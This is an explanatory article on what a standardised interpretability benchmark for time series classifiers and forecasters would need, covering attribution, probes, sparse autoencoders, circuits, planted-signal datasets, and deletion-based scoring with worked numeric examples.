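# Interpretability benchmarks for time series models: what a standardised suite would need to measure

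## What does it mean to interpret a time series model, and what would a benchmark score?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the voltage of a heart trace, the hourly demand on an electricity grid or the load on a server. Most machine learning models for such data are classifiers or forecasters. A classifier assigns a label to a whole series, such as "healthy" or "arrhythmia" for a heart trace. A forecaster estimates future values from the values so far.

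Interpretability is the study of what a model learned in training and how it produces its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Dozens of methods now produce explanations of time series models, and a benchmark would be a shared test of which ones are correct. Building one requires knowing what kinds of claims researchers make about these models and what evidence would refute each kind.

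### From measurements to hidden states

For example, a model might receive a city's hourly electricity demand over 14 days, 336 values in all, and have to forecast the 24 hours of day 15. Demand swings 100 megawatts either side of 400 every day. At the start of day 10, a factory opens and adds a constant 60 megawatts, a change statisticians call a level shift.

At each hour, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state, a vector of internal values, from the current measurement and the previous hidden state. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic version, in slightly different symbols, as hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), where W, U and b are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. By the last hour, a single vector has to hold everything the network has kept about the cycle and the factory. A convolutional network instead slides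 short filters along the series. A filter that subtracts the average of one 24-hour stretch from the average of the next would respond only around the start of day 10.

Transformers work on a list of tokens. Each layer uses attention to update a token's hidden state with a weighted mix of the other tokens' states. A series of real numbers has no ready-made units like the words in text, and *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) treats the choice of token as a question that forecasting inherited from language modelling. The original Chronos model makes each value a token by rescaling it and rounding it to a fixed level (*Chronicle*, 2026), of which there are 4,096 (*Dissecting Chronos*, 2026). Most newer models cut the series into patches, which are contiguous stretches that do not overlap (*Timestral*, 2026).

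Splitting the demand series into 48-hour patches gives seven patches. The model multiplies the 48 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get a longer vector, and each transformer layer then updates the seven vectors. The factory opens halfway through the fifth patch, which covers days 9 and 10, so no hidden state represents only the hour of the opening. Patch boundaries can also cut across the daily cycle. Toto, a forecaster for server and application telemetry, splits 1,024 values into 16 patches of 64 (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026, *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*). On hourly data, 64 values cover two days and 16 hours, so each patch would start at a different time of day from the one before.

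A time series foundation model is a large model of this sort, pretrained on many series, that forecasts new ones without further training. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents one current example, and TimesFM is another. Chronos-2 is an encoder, in which attention runs in both directions. TimesFM and Toto are causal decoders, in which each position draws only on earlier ones and predicts the next patch. This difference affects what researchers can read from hidden states. In a decoder, the hidden state of the fourth patch cannot contain information about the factory, which opens later, but in an encoder it can.

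Many of these models output a distribution instead of a single number, usually as quantiles. A forecast might put a 90% chance on demand staying below 540 megawatts at 18:00. A common error measure for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that demand will be at most z, y is the actual demand, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. An input can widen the forecast distribution without moving its median, so anyone explaining a probabilistic forecast has to specify whether they are explaining the median, a quantile, the spread or the error.

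### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a foundation model correctly forecasts that demand on day 15 will swing around 460 megawatts. One researcher might say which hours the forecast depended on, another what the network represents internally, and a third how the network computes the forecast.

Attribution gives each input value a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for small changes in that value. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real series, then multiplies each value's average by its difference from the baseline. If days 10 to 14 score highest, a researcher can test the scores by changing the values on those days. The scores hold up if the forecast moves about as much as they imply, and if equally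 large changes to low-scoring days hardly move it.

Claims about what the model represents concern its hidden states. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from them. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated synthetic series with known parameters, pooled each layer's hidden states into one vector, and fitted a linear function to predict the parameter from that vector. In Chronos and MOMENT, another foundation model, these probes recovered level shifts and trend slopes well from early layers. Frequency content was among the hardest properties to recover. To support the claim "the model represents the size of the shift" for the demand series, a probe must recover a shift of about 60 megawatts without having been trained on that series. The claim also needs controls, because the shift is already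 present in the input. If a probe on the raw values, or on the same network with random weights, does equally well, the result is no evidence that the network learned anything about shifts from training.

A sparse autoencoder can support the same kind of claim without a property chosen in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, trained several on PatchTST, a patch-based forecaster. On one dataset of electricity transformer measurements, their own version used about 231 of its 2,048 features per token. A researcher may find a feature that is active on the fifth patch and label it "level shift". The label is right if the feature responds to shifts of many sizes in many places, but not to other patterns such as a steady upward trend or high demand in general. Liu and Xie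 add that a feature can closely track slope or volatility even when the forecast is insensitive to that feature.

The strongest claims are about mechanism, the series of internal steps from input to output. A circuit is the subset of components and connections said to carry out a given task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuit analysis as the search for the components causally responsible for a behaviour. For the demand forecast, a circuit claim might be that one attention head in the third layer compares the days before and after the opening, and a later layer adds the difference to the daily shape. Two interventions can provide evidence for or against this claim.

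Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on a different input. Here the natural choice for that input is a twin series with the same noise and no factory. If the circuit claim is right, copying that head's output from the twin run into the original run should lower the forecast from 460 towards 400, and copying the output of unrelated heads should not. A harder test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks that the forecast stays near 460. The claim is doubtful if the forecast also stays there when the circuit itself is ablated, or if keeping a random set of components of equal size preserves the forecast just as well.

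Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. A probe can detect a property that the model does not use in its forecast, and a correct list of important hours does not show which circuit produces the forecast, because many different circuits could rely on the same hours.

### What is informative and what the model uses

Two models can make the same forecast from different inputs. For example, one simple forecaster copies the value from 24 hours before, and another averages the same hour over the five days since the factory opened (days 10 to 14). On noise-free data, both predict day 15 exactly. For each hour it predicts, the copying forecaster depends on one past value, with a gradient of 1, while the averaging forecaster depends on five, with a gradient of 0.2 each. All five days are informative in the data, but only the averaging forecaster uses them all. A benchmark that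 marked all five days as the right answer would penalise a perfect explanation of the copying forecaster.

Published reference answers often identify inputs that the model may not rely on. For a heart-trace dataset, *TimeSAE* (2026) takes the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat, as the true explanation of an arrhythmia classifier, but a classifier could rely on the spacing between beats. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke parts of a storage cluster and recorded 171 measurements every minute. Their labels flag only the measurements of the component they broke. But a server failure disturbs measurements across the whole cluster, so an anomaly detector may respond to an unflagged one. The labels are a good test of whether a method helps engineers find the broken part, but they are a valid test of whether it describes the detector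 correctly only if the detector relies on the flagged measurements.

### Why the eye is a poor judge

In a photograph, a person can often see that a saliency map highlights the cat. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) argues that user studies are of limited help for time series because people struggle to see what information the data contain. Some time series are exceptions, such as heart traces, which cardiologists read with confidence. Even then, an explanation that looks sensible to a cardiologist matches cardiology but may not match what the network learned.

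Neighbouring values are also a problem because they carry overlapping information. Demand at 18:00 is close to the average of demand at 17:00 and 19:00. If a tester deletes the 18:00 value and fills the gap from its neighbours, the series barely changes, and even a model that depends heavily on that hour gives nearly the same forecast. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) notes that some metrics assume the relevance of each input is independent of the others, an assumption that time series violate.

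The single time step may also be the wrong unit for an explanation. The daily cycle in the demand series is a single frequency component, one cycle per 24 hours, but it is spread over all 336 values. Peter and colleagues show the same thing with speech. They trained a network to tell female from male speakers saying the word "nine", and it made no errors on the test set. For one recording of each, relevance scores over time were scattered across the peaks of the waveform. When converted to frequencies, the scores were concentrated in the usual pitch range of each sex, 165 to 255 hertz for women and 90 to 155 for men. Of the 51 explanation methods in the software they reviewed, only one can produce explanations in frequencies, and none of the 52 evaluation metrics was designed to score such explanations.

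For forecasters, the natural unit is often the lag, the distance back in time from the value being predicted. *NVExplain* (2026) maps importance by lag and forecast horizon, and treats smoother maps as easier to read. But a map that is easy to read may still be inaccurate. The true map for the copying forecaster is a single sharp line at 24 hours, so a smooth map would be false.

### The parts of a benchmark

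Most leaderboards for time series rank forecasters. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), for instance, compares them by forecast error and puts TimesFM 3.0 first in most of its comparisons. An interpretability benchmark holds the forecaster fixed and scores the explanation method. A poor forecaster is a perfectly good test case, since a correct explanation of it would describe how it goes wrong. Such a benchmark needs six parts:

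- Models, with frozen weights, so that everyone explains the same network.
- Inputs, real or synthetic, including some that submitters have not seen.
- A reference answer or a test. A reference answer can come from a planted signal (a pattern put at a known place in synthetic data) or from a network with a mechanism known in advance. Where neither exists, an intervention has to take its place. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.
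- A score, which turns the match between explanation and reference, or the result of the intervention, into a number.
- Controls, which show what a worthless explanation would score. Mavani and colleagues compare their probes with models trained on the raw input, with a randomly initialised network and with shuffled labels. The comparison can be sobering: Toto's hidden states gave a score of 0.471 for the number of parallel measurements in a series, and a network trained on the raw input reached 0.961.
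- Rules for submission, which settle what submitters may tune, on which data, and what code they must hand in.

Peter and colleagues show why the last item is needed. They ran integrated gradients on one heart-trace classifier through two software libraries, with the same baseline and number of steps. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14 across 443 test traces. The libraries disagreed about which inputs mattered, so a leaderboard entry that named only the method would be ambiguous.

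### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no public suite appears to cover attribution, representation and mechanism together for time series models. Existing benchmarks are partial, and most are for attribution.

XTSC-Bench supplies datasets, models and metrics for explanations of classifiers, including synthetic data from a 2020 saliency benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. Höllig and colleagues used it to test 11 methods and concluded that the methods need to become more robust and reliable, especially on series with several channels. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for testing attribution methods on synthetic data with known answers. Peter and colleagues found six maintained frameworks for explaining time series classifiers. Only two of these include datasets with known answers, all synthetic, and only two of the 52 metrics were developed for time series.

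TSEVAL, the protocol that Liu and Xie published with their autoencoder, is the nearest thing to a benchmark for claims about representation. It checks a feature on six points, including how well the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state, whether the feature tracks a measurable pattern, and how the forecast changes without the feature. Because it has no models whose true features are known, it can identify bad features but not confirm that a feature is good. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares what probes can read from nine foundation models with how the forecasts respond when the underlying process changes. Its reference answers are exact by construction, but its scores describe the models rather than rank explanation methods.

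Two other recent benchmarks are less relevant than they sound. *TimeLitmus* (2026) uses 4,856 records from finance and traffic to examine explanations of predictions based on both a time series and a written description of an event. *DoTime* (2026) generates series in which the effects of interventions are known, and tests estimates of those effects rather than explanations of a trained network.

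The largest gap is in benchmarks for circuits. Language-model researchers have MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, and InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose circuits are known by design. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to 84 circuits with 163 annotated components. Time series forecasting models have no equivalent, and the research needed to build one is still new. In March 2026, *Dissecting Chronos* identified only one earlier mechanistic analysis of a time series transformer, which studied a small custom classifier.

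## If we plant the signal in the data, do we know what the model uses?

Real series rarely come with a list of the values that a model relies on, so researchers who test attribution methods often generate the series themselves and add a pattern at a place they choose. They then know which values are informative and can check an attribution against them. However, this knowledge is about the data, and a network trained on the data may use only part of the pattern, or something the researchers did not intend.

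### From noise to a score

A planted-signal benchmark for classifiers takes four steps:

1. Generate a background series n, such as random noise or a random walk.
2. Add a pattern f inside a chosen window, so that the series is x = n + f. Record a mask, which is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, with a different pattern for each class and the window in a random place, so that position does not give away the class. Train a network on most of the series and check its accuracy on the rest.
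4. Run an attribution method on the trained network and compare its scores with the mask.

For a forecaster, the pattern also has to change the future values, or the network has no reason to learn it.

As a toy example, take a series of ten steps with a pattern at steps 4 to 6. An attribution method returns these scores, which add up to 1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
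| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If we flag the three steps with the highest scores, we get steps 4, 5 and 7. Precision is the share of flagged steps that lie in the mask, here 2 of 3. Recall is the share of steps in the mask that are flagged, also 2 of 3. Flagging the next-highest step, step 6, raises precision to 3/4 and recall to 1.

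Both numbers depend on the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) covers every cut-off. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each planted step. Here the precision is 1 at step 4, 1 at step 5 and 3/4 at step 6, so the AUPR is 0.92. Random scores would reach about 0.3, which is p, the share of time steps in the mask, so the same method looks better on longer patterns. A benchmark can correct for this by reporting (AUPR − p) / (1 − p), as Baer, Grau and colleagues did in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). The corrected score is 0 at chance level and 0.88 in this example.

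Relevance mass is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. In the toy example, it is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.61. The ranking is nearly right, but 39% of the score lies on steps without any signal.

### Right time, wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind across several architectures. They combined ten layouts of the informative region with seven kinds of background to make 70 synthetic datasets. Each series had 50 channels (which they call features) and 50 time steps. The region could be a box in the middle, a box that moved from series to series, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to every value in the region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

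They trained four architectures: an LSTM (a common recurrent network), an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network for sequences, and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, and tested ten attribution methods and a random baseline on these networks.

The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to almost every channel, informative or not. In many cases they did little better than random scores. Precision and recall depended more on the architecture than on the method.

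One explanation is that attribution methods work worse on some architectures. Another is that the four architectures rely on different parts of the same planted region, so no single mask is correct for all of them. Ismail and colleagues also fed the data to an image network, and reshaped multichannel series into one long channel. The attributions became much clearer, so they blamed the mixing of time and channels for the earlier results. But each change also required training a new network, which may have relied on different values.

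Their recall figures also need some care, because they weight each planted value by the score the method itself gave it. With three flagged steps, the toy example would have a weighted recall of 0.55 / 0.61 = 0.90 instead of 0.67. A method that put its whole score on step 4 would have a weighted recall of 1 after finding a third of the pattern.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method and treats time and channel separately:

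1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attributions, and add up how much they changed. This is the relevance of that time step.
2. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This is the relevance of the channel.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score.

On the convolutional network with plain gradients, rescaling raised AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 for the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving one. Without a threshold, rescaling a series of 50 by 50 values needs about 2,550 attribution maps instead of one. Höllig and colleagues tested rescaling on new data in XTSC-Bench, and the gains were uneven. On single-channel series, it improved the relevance mass of plain gradients but worsened that of Gradient SHAP, a related method. Methods without rescaling did slightly better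 at ranking the planted values first.

### Later designs

XTSC-Bench uses Ismail and colleagues' method of generating data for its 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets. It mainly adds shared trained networks, one convolutional and one LSTM for each dataset. It covers only classifiers.

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) presented the attribution method TimeX together with four synthetic datasets whose patterns are harder to reduce to "these values are higher". In one, the class depends on whether spikes point up or down and whether they recur every 10 or 17 steps. In two others, it depends on a combination of rising and falling stretches, in one channel or scattered over several. In the last, the signal is an unusually quiet stretch. Results for the same method varied greatly between datasets.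 Integrated gradients had an AUPR of 0.87 on the quiet stretches and 0.33 on the trends scattered over several channels. A suite with a single type of pattern could therefore produce almost any ranking of methods. These four datasets are also for classification.

Each research group used to write its own generator, but *xaitimesynth* provides the usual method as reusable software. Users specify a background and a pattern for each class and channel. The package adds them together, records the mask and computes eight scores, including AUPR and relevance mass. It does not include trained networks, and it is again designed for classification.

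For forecasting, the reference answer can be the rule that generates the series. Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, built ten datasets with known lags and known links between series. In one, each new value is the average of the values three and seven steps earlier, with occasional noise. In another, two series drive each other. They trained four forecasters with built-in attention and checked whether the attention weights pointed to the true series and lags.

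Most of the forecasters predicted well with the wrong weights. With five independent series, one model should have put nearly all its weight on each series' own past, but its average weights were all between 0.18 and 0.22, indistinguishable from an even split. Only one of the four, IMV-LSTM, correctly identified the driving series on most datasets, and it failed when the value of another series determined which rule applied.

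The most informative dataset uses the logistic map, a simple equation that can settle on a constant value or become chaotic depending on one parameter. When the series settled on a constant value, IMV-LSTM's forecasts were almost perfect but its attention weights were completely wrong. In the chaotic regime, the weights were nearly right for the two series that follow the map. Barić and colleagues conclude that a model need not learn the true process if the data are too easy. A benchmark therefore can't treat low forecast error as evidence that the model uses the planted cause.

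A mask or a list of lags identifies only which inputs matter. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also measures how much they matter. SHAP scores each input by its average effect on the output across all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The study applied SHAP to the process that generated the data and compared the result with the explanations of a trained forecaster. The two agreed closely, except that the forecaster's explanations gave the month too little importance. The comparison cannot show whether the explanations understated the month's importance or the forecaster had failed to learn its full effect.

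The most detailed forecasting design so far is in an appendix to Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. Each series has four channels, 96 past steps and 24 future ones. For each channel, the generator works as follows:

past = level + scale × (cycle + distraction + z × driver + noise)

future = level + scale × (cycle + z × response + noise)

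Here z is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The driver is a short pulse or a ramp, and the response is its effect on the future. The distraction is a mix of waves that appears only in the past, so a good forecaster should ignore it. The mask marks only the driver, although the forecast also depends on level, scale and cycle. Every added shape averages to zero over the past window, so the average level does not reveal whether there was a driver.

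This is a fair test of IB-Forecast, the model Zheng and colleagues propose, because it removes level, scale and cycle before it selects inputs. An ordinary forecaster does not separate these out. In the electricity example, every hour since the factory opened is evidence for the new level of 460 megawatts, so an attribution of the whole forecast should spread some of its score over all of those hours. That attribution would look imprecise when measured against a driver-only mask.

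A fairer score for ordinary forecasters would compare attributions with and without the driver. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) takes a similar approach. It adds synthetic anomalies to real demand series and scores only the change in the attributions, because the correct attributions for the original series are unknown.

### When a correct attribution scores badly

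All of these designs need the trained network to rely on what the researchers planted. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, nothing guarantees this.

By a rough calculation, a network might need very little of the planted signal. In the fixed-box data of Ismail and colleagues with independent Gaussian noise, each value in the box has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the sum of any three values gives the right class 96% of the time, which is above the 95% bar for accuracy. The normal-sized box has more than 875 such values, so a perfect attribution for a network that used only three would have a precision of 1 but a recall below 0.4%. Trained networks probably use many more than three, but we cannot tell how many from their accuracy.

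Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative values. For the same reason, Queen and colleagues treat recall as less important than precision on their synthetic data. In their spike data, for example, two neighbouring spikes are enough to tell a 10-step rhythm from a 17-step one, but the mask marks every spike.

Precision can be misleading too. In one version of their test, Zheng and colleagues planted a pulse with a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the same channel, and left the copy out of the mask. They scored explanations by AUROC, the probability that a random value inside the mask ranks above a random value outside it, where 0.5 is chance. IB-Forecast scored between 0.85 and 0.88 with a strong penalty on the amount of input it used, but only between 0.09 and 0.36 with a weaker penalty, because it had learned to use the copy.

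Apart from level, scale and cycle, IB-Forecast can use only the inputs listed in its explanation. The explanation was therefore accurate in both cases, and the low score reflected which inputs the model used. Using the copy may not be a mistake, because noise and distraction partly hide the original pulse and a second reading of it can improve the forecast.

Shortcuts are harder to notice because researchers don't plant them deliberately. Baer and colleagues used series of 150 steps with one pattern each. In one dataset, the pattern was an upward shift of 2 that lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. They standardised the series before training. If this means subtracting each series' own average and dividing by its own standard deviation, the background averages about −0.31 in the class with the shorter shift and −0.57 in the class with the longer one. This difference alone would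 nearly always identify the class, but the mask labels every background step as uninformative.

Both networks classified this dataset perfectly, but the attributions for the class with the longer shift were close to chance on average. Baer and colleagues suspect that the attributions focus on the edges of the shift instead of the whole window. The score would also be lower if the networks relied on the background. In either case, the attributions might correctly show what the networks use.

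### Checking that the network relies on the signal

The simplest answer is to plant only one signal. If it is the only difference between the classes and the network is accurate, the network must be using it somehow. *xaitimesynth* states this assumption and warns that it fails if the generator leaves other differences between the classes, such as in their overall statistics. A single signal can also be redundant within its window, since a few steps of a long pattern may be enough to identify the class.

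A direct check is to remove the signal and see whether the output changes. With real data, a tester has to guess what the series would have looked like without the pattern. With synthetic data, the generator can supply the same background without it, or draw fresh values from the same distribution. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make this the reference answer itself. They define the true importance of a component S as

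g = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the trained model's output. If a network ignores a planted pattern, its reference importance is then zero, and an attribution method that also gives it zero is right.

This definition fails when components are redundant. Suppose a series contains the same pulse twice and a network reports an event if it detects at least one. Removing either pulse alone does not change the answer, so both have an importance of zero, although removing both reverses it. A benchmark can test every combination of components, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 3 for two pulses to 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The definition also favours attribution methods that remove one part of the input at a time, since they estimate nearly the same quantity. Removing a whole pattern also does not show which of its time steps the network used. Removing smaller pieces would,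 but that is scoring by deletion, which has its own difficulties.

A third safeguard is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Barić and colleagues trained a convolutional forecaster ten times on the two series that drive each other. Whenever the forecaster identified a cause, it identified a single series as the driver of both, the first in 70% of runs and the second in 30%. Training it only once would have produced a definite answer, with no sign that the answer varied between runs.

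If the networks differ in what they rely on, each needs its own reference answer. Even if they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut. Repeated training shows how much a result depends on chance, but identifying the correct attribution for any one network requires knowing its internal computation in advance.

In the meantime, a suite should report each network's removal test result alongside its attribution scores, and exclude networks that ignore the planted signal. It should also treat recall as a useful measure of how much of the pattern a method highlights, not as a measure of correctness.

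### Which properties of the data to vary

Autocorrelation, the similarity of a series to its own recent past, affects which values are useful to a classifier. In one of the backgrounds that Ismail and colleagues used, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, so the value just before a planted window is a good predictor of the background inside it. A good classifier could subtract that value from those in the window, and it would then be using a value that the mask marks as uninformative. A suite should test the same pattern on backgrounds ranging from independent noise to strong autocorrelation, and apply the removal test to the surrounding values as well.

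A benchmark should vary the lag between cause and effect across the whole input window. Barić and colleagues used lags of up to nine steps and gave the models ten steps of history, so the window always contained the cause. Even so, the recurrent models tended to weight the beginning or end of the window regardless of the true lag. Placing the same cause at different positions in a longer window would expose this bias. For time series foundation models, some causes should also span two patches.

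Some signals, like the daily cycle in the electricity example, don't occur at a particular time, so a mask over time steps would have to mark every step. Queen and colleagues vary the rhythm in their spike data but still mark positions, while Zheng and colleagues leave the cycle out of the mask. A suite needs some datasets with masks over frequencies, and a rule for converting attributions over time into attributions over frequencies.

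A dataset can have signals in several channels without any interaction between them. Ismail and colleagues shifted all the informative channels in the same direction, so each was informative by itself. In the forecasting data of Zheng and colleagues, each driver affects only its own channel. A stricter test would make the label depend on whether two pulses in different channels point in the same direction. Neither pulse alone would then predict the label, and an attribution method would have to credit both. In the data of Barić and colleagues, series do drive one another. Their switching dataset, in which the value of one series determines whether that series or another one drives the rest, is a good template for forecasting.

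Missing values have had the least attention. Barić and colleagues deliberately tested only complete data, and Queen and colleagues examined irregular sampling in an experiment separate from their four synthetic datasets. A suite should delete values at random in some datasets and under specific conditions in others. If a sensor tends to fail under heavy load, the gap is informative, but a mask that covers only recorded values cannot mark it.

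## Can an explanation be scored by deleting the inputs it calls important?

Planted signals exist only in synthetic data. On real series, researchers usually change the values that an attribution ranks highest and measure how the output responds. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly. But most models need a value at every time step, so the tester has to replace each deleted value with something else.

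### The basic test

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used a typical version for classifiers:

1. Rank the time steps by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top 2% of steps, run the unchanged network on the altered series, and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next 2%, and continue up to 50%.
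4. Repeat the process from the bottom of the ranking.

The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting curves. Suppose deleting the top-ranked steps lowers the probability to 0.70, 0.40 and then 0.25, while deleting the bottom-ranked steps lowers it to 0.95, 0.90 and then 0.85. The gaps are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.60, so the score is 0.45. The maximum is 1, a useless ranking scores about 0, and a negative score means the bottom-ranked steps mattered more.

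For forecasting models, the test measures how much the forecast changes. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) compared eleven attribution methods on five forecasting models, using hourly data on electricity use and road traffic. Each model forecast 24 hours from the previous 96. Islam and Fox replaced the 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of input values that each method ranked highest, and averaged the changes in the forecast to get a score called comprehensiveness. They then kept only the highest-ranked values and replaced the rest. The resulting change, called sufficiency, should be small.

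A method can rank best on one of the two scores and worst on the other. For iTransformer, the most accurate of the five models, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness on the electricity data (16.1, against 12.7 for WinTSR, the method Islam and Fox propose) but the worst sufficiency (24.8, against 14.5). Averaged over both scores, WinTSR ranked first and feature ablation, a simple method, ranked second. Both may have had an advantage because, much like the test, they replace input values and measure the change in the output.

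The comparison also has no random ranking to show what a worthless attribution would score. *NVExplain* includes one in its test, which replaces the top lags with the dataset mean. The random ranking passed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the dataset, and attention weights did slightly worse than the random ranking on two of the four datasets. The order of the methods also varied by dataset. Integrated gradients had the highest pass rate on one (76%), but on weather data it beat only the random ranking.

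*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses the gap between deleting inputs in attribution order and deleting them in random order as the score. Across 30 series, the average gap was clearly above zero, but individual series differed substantially from it. A result like this supports trust in the method overall, but not in its explanation of any particular forecast.

Some tests, such as the one in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), measure the rise in the model's error instead of the change in its output. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object that this makes the score depend on the true labels, when the question is about the model. If a demand forecasting model relies on a faulty sensor, deleting the sensor's readings may reduce the error, and an attribution that correctly identified the sensor would get a bad score. Measuring the change in output avoids this problem.

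### What to put in the gap

In the electricity example, average demand rises from 400 to 460 megawatts when the factory opens on day 10. Suppose an attribution gives its highest scores to the 24 hours of day 13. The tester could replace them in several ways:

| Replacement for day 13 | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero | A day-long blackout |
| Mean of the whole series | A flat day at 421 megawatts, with no daily cycle |
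| Straight line between the neighbouring hours | A nearly flat day, at the level of demand around midnight |
| Random noise | A day of sudden jumps from hour to hour |
| A copy of day 12 | The same values as before |
| A copy of day 5 | An ordinary day, but with the factory closed |

The first four are unlike anything in ordinary demand data. If the forecast changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to a strange input. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), one of the first papers to apply the test to time series, warned that a zero can look like an anomaly. Interpolation has a further problem in forecasting, because the most recent values often matter most and a gap at the end of the series has a neighbour on only one side.

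The last two rows are both realistic. Copying day 12 puts back everything the tester meant to remove, so even a forecast that depends entirely on day 13 would not change. Copying day 5 keeps the daily cycle and removes only the factory's demand, so it tests whether the model uses day 13 to estimate the level of demand.

A generative model can replace a segment with a new, plausible one instead of a copy. *GRAIL* (2026) uses this approach and scores a method by the rank correlation between its attributions and the explained model's response when each region is regenerated. GRAIL's own attributions beat twelve other methods on every dataset, with correlations of up to 0.92. However, these attributions appear to be based on the same kind of removal as the test, which gives them an advantage. The result also depends on how well the generator models the data.

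Deleting single steps also tests something different from deleting whole intervals. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that changing isolated points does not show whether a classifier has learned how values depend on each other over time. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared nine ways of replacing single steps and seven ways of replacing intervals. They also recorded the distance between the original and altered series, which helps to show whether an effect came from changing the right steps or from making a large change.

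The values used to replace deleted inputs can reverse a result. Baer and colleagues tested the attribution method feature occlusion on a convolutional network, using Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip manufacturing. Feature occlusion had the best degradation score of the five methods tested (0.278) when they replaced inputs with zero, and the worst (−0.204) when they used Gaussian noise.

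Their results also differed greatly between classes. Suppose a network has learned that large vibrations indicate a machine fault. Replacing values with zero makes a faulty series look healthy, but a healthy series just looks healthier. The prediction for healthy series therefore hardly changes, however good the attribution is. To make such differences visible, Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two classes' average scores:

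adjusted score = average score − ½ |score of class 1 − score of class 0|

On FordA, a fault-detection dataset, this adjustment reduced one score for feature occlusion from 0.205 to −0.001. Because the two classes had equal numbers of series, one class must have scored about 0.41 before the adjustment and the other about zero.

Attribution methods often need replacement values too, and these can interact with the ones used in the test. SHAP, for example, needs values to stand in for missing inputs. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tried zeros and training averages. The choice usually made little difference, but for one network on a dataset of star brightness, its effect on the score depended on which replacement value the test used. A test that uses the same replacement value as an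 attribution method may favour that method.

### Retraining after deletion

One way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar replacement values is to train a new network on data that contains them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for images as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester deletes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network of the same design, and measures its accuracy. The new network has learned that the replacement value carries no information, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted inputs were informative.

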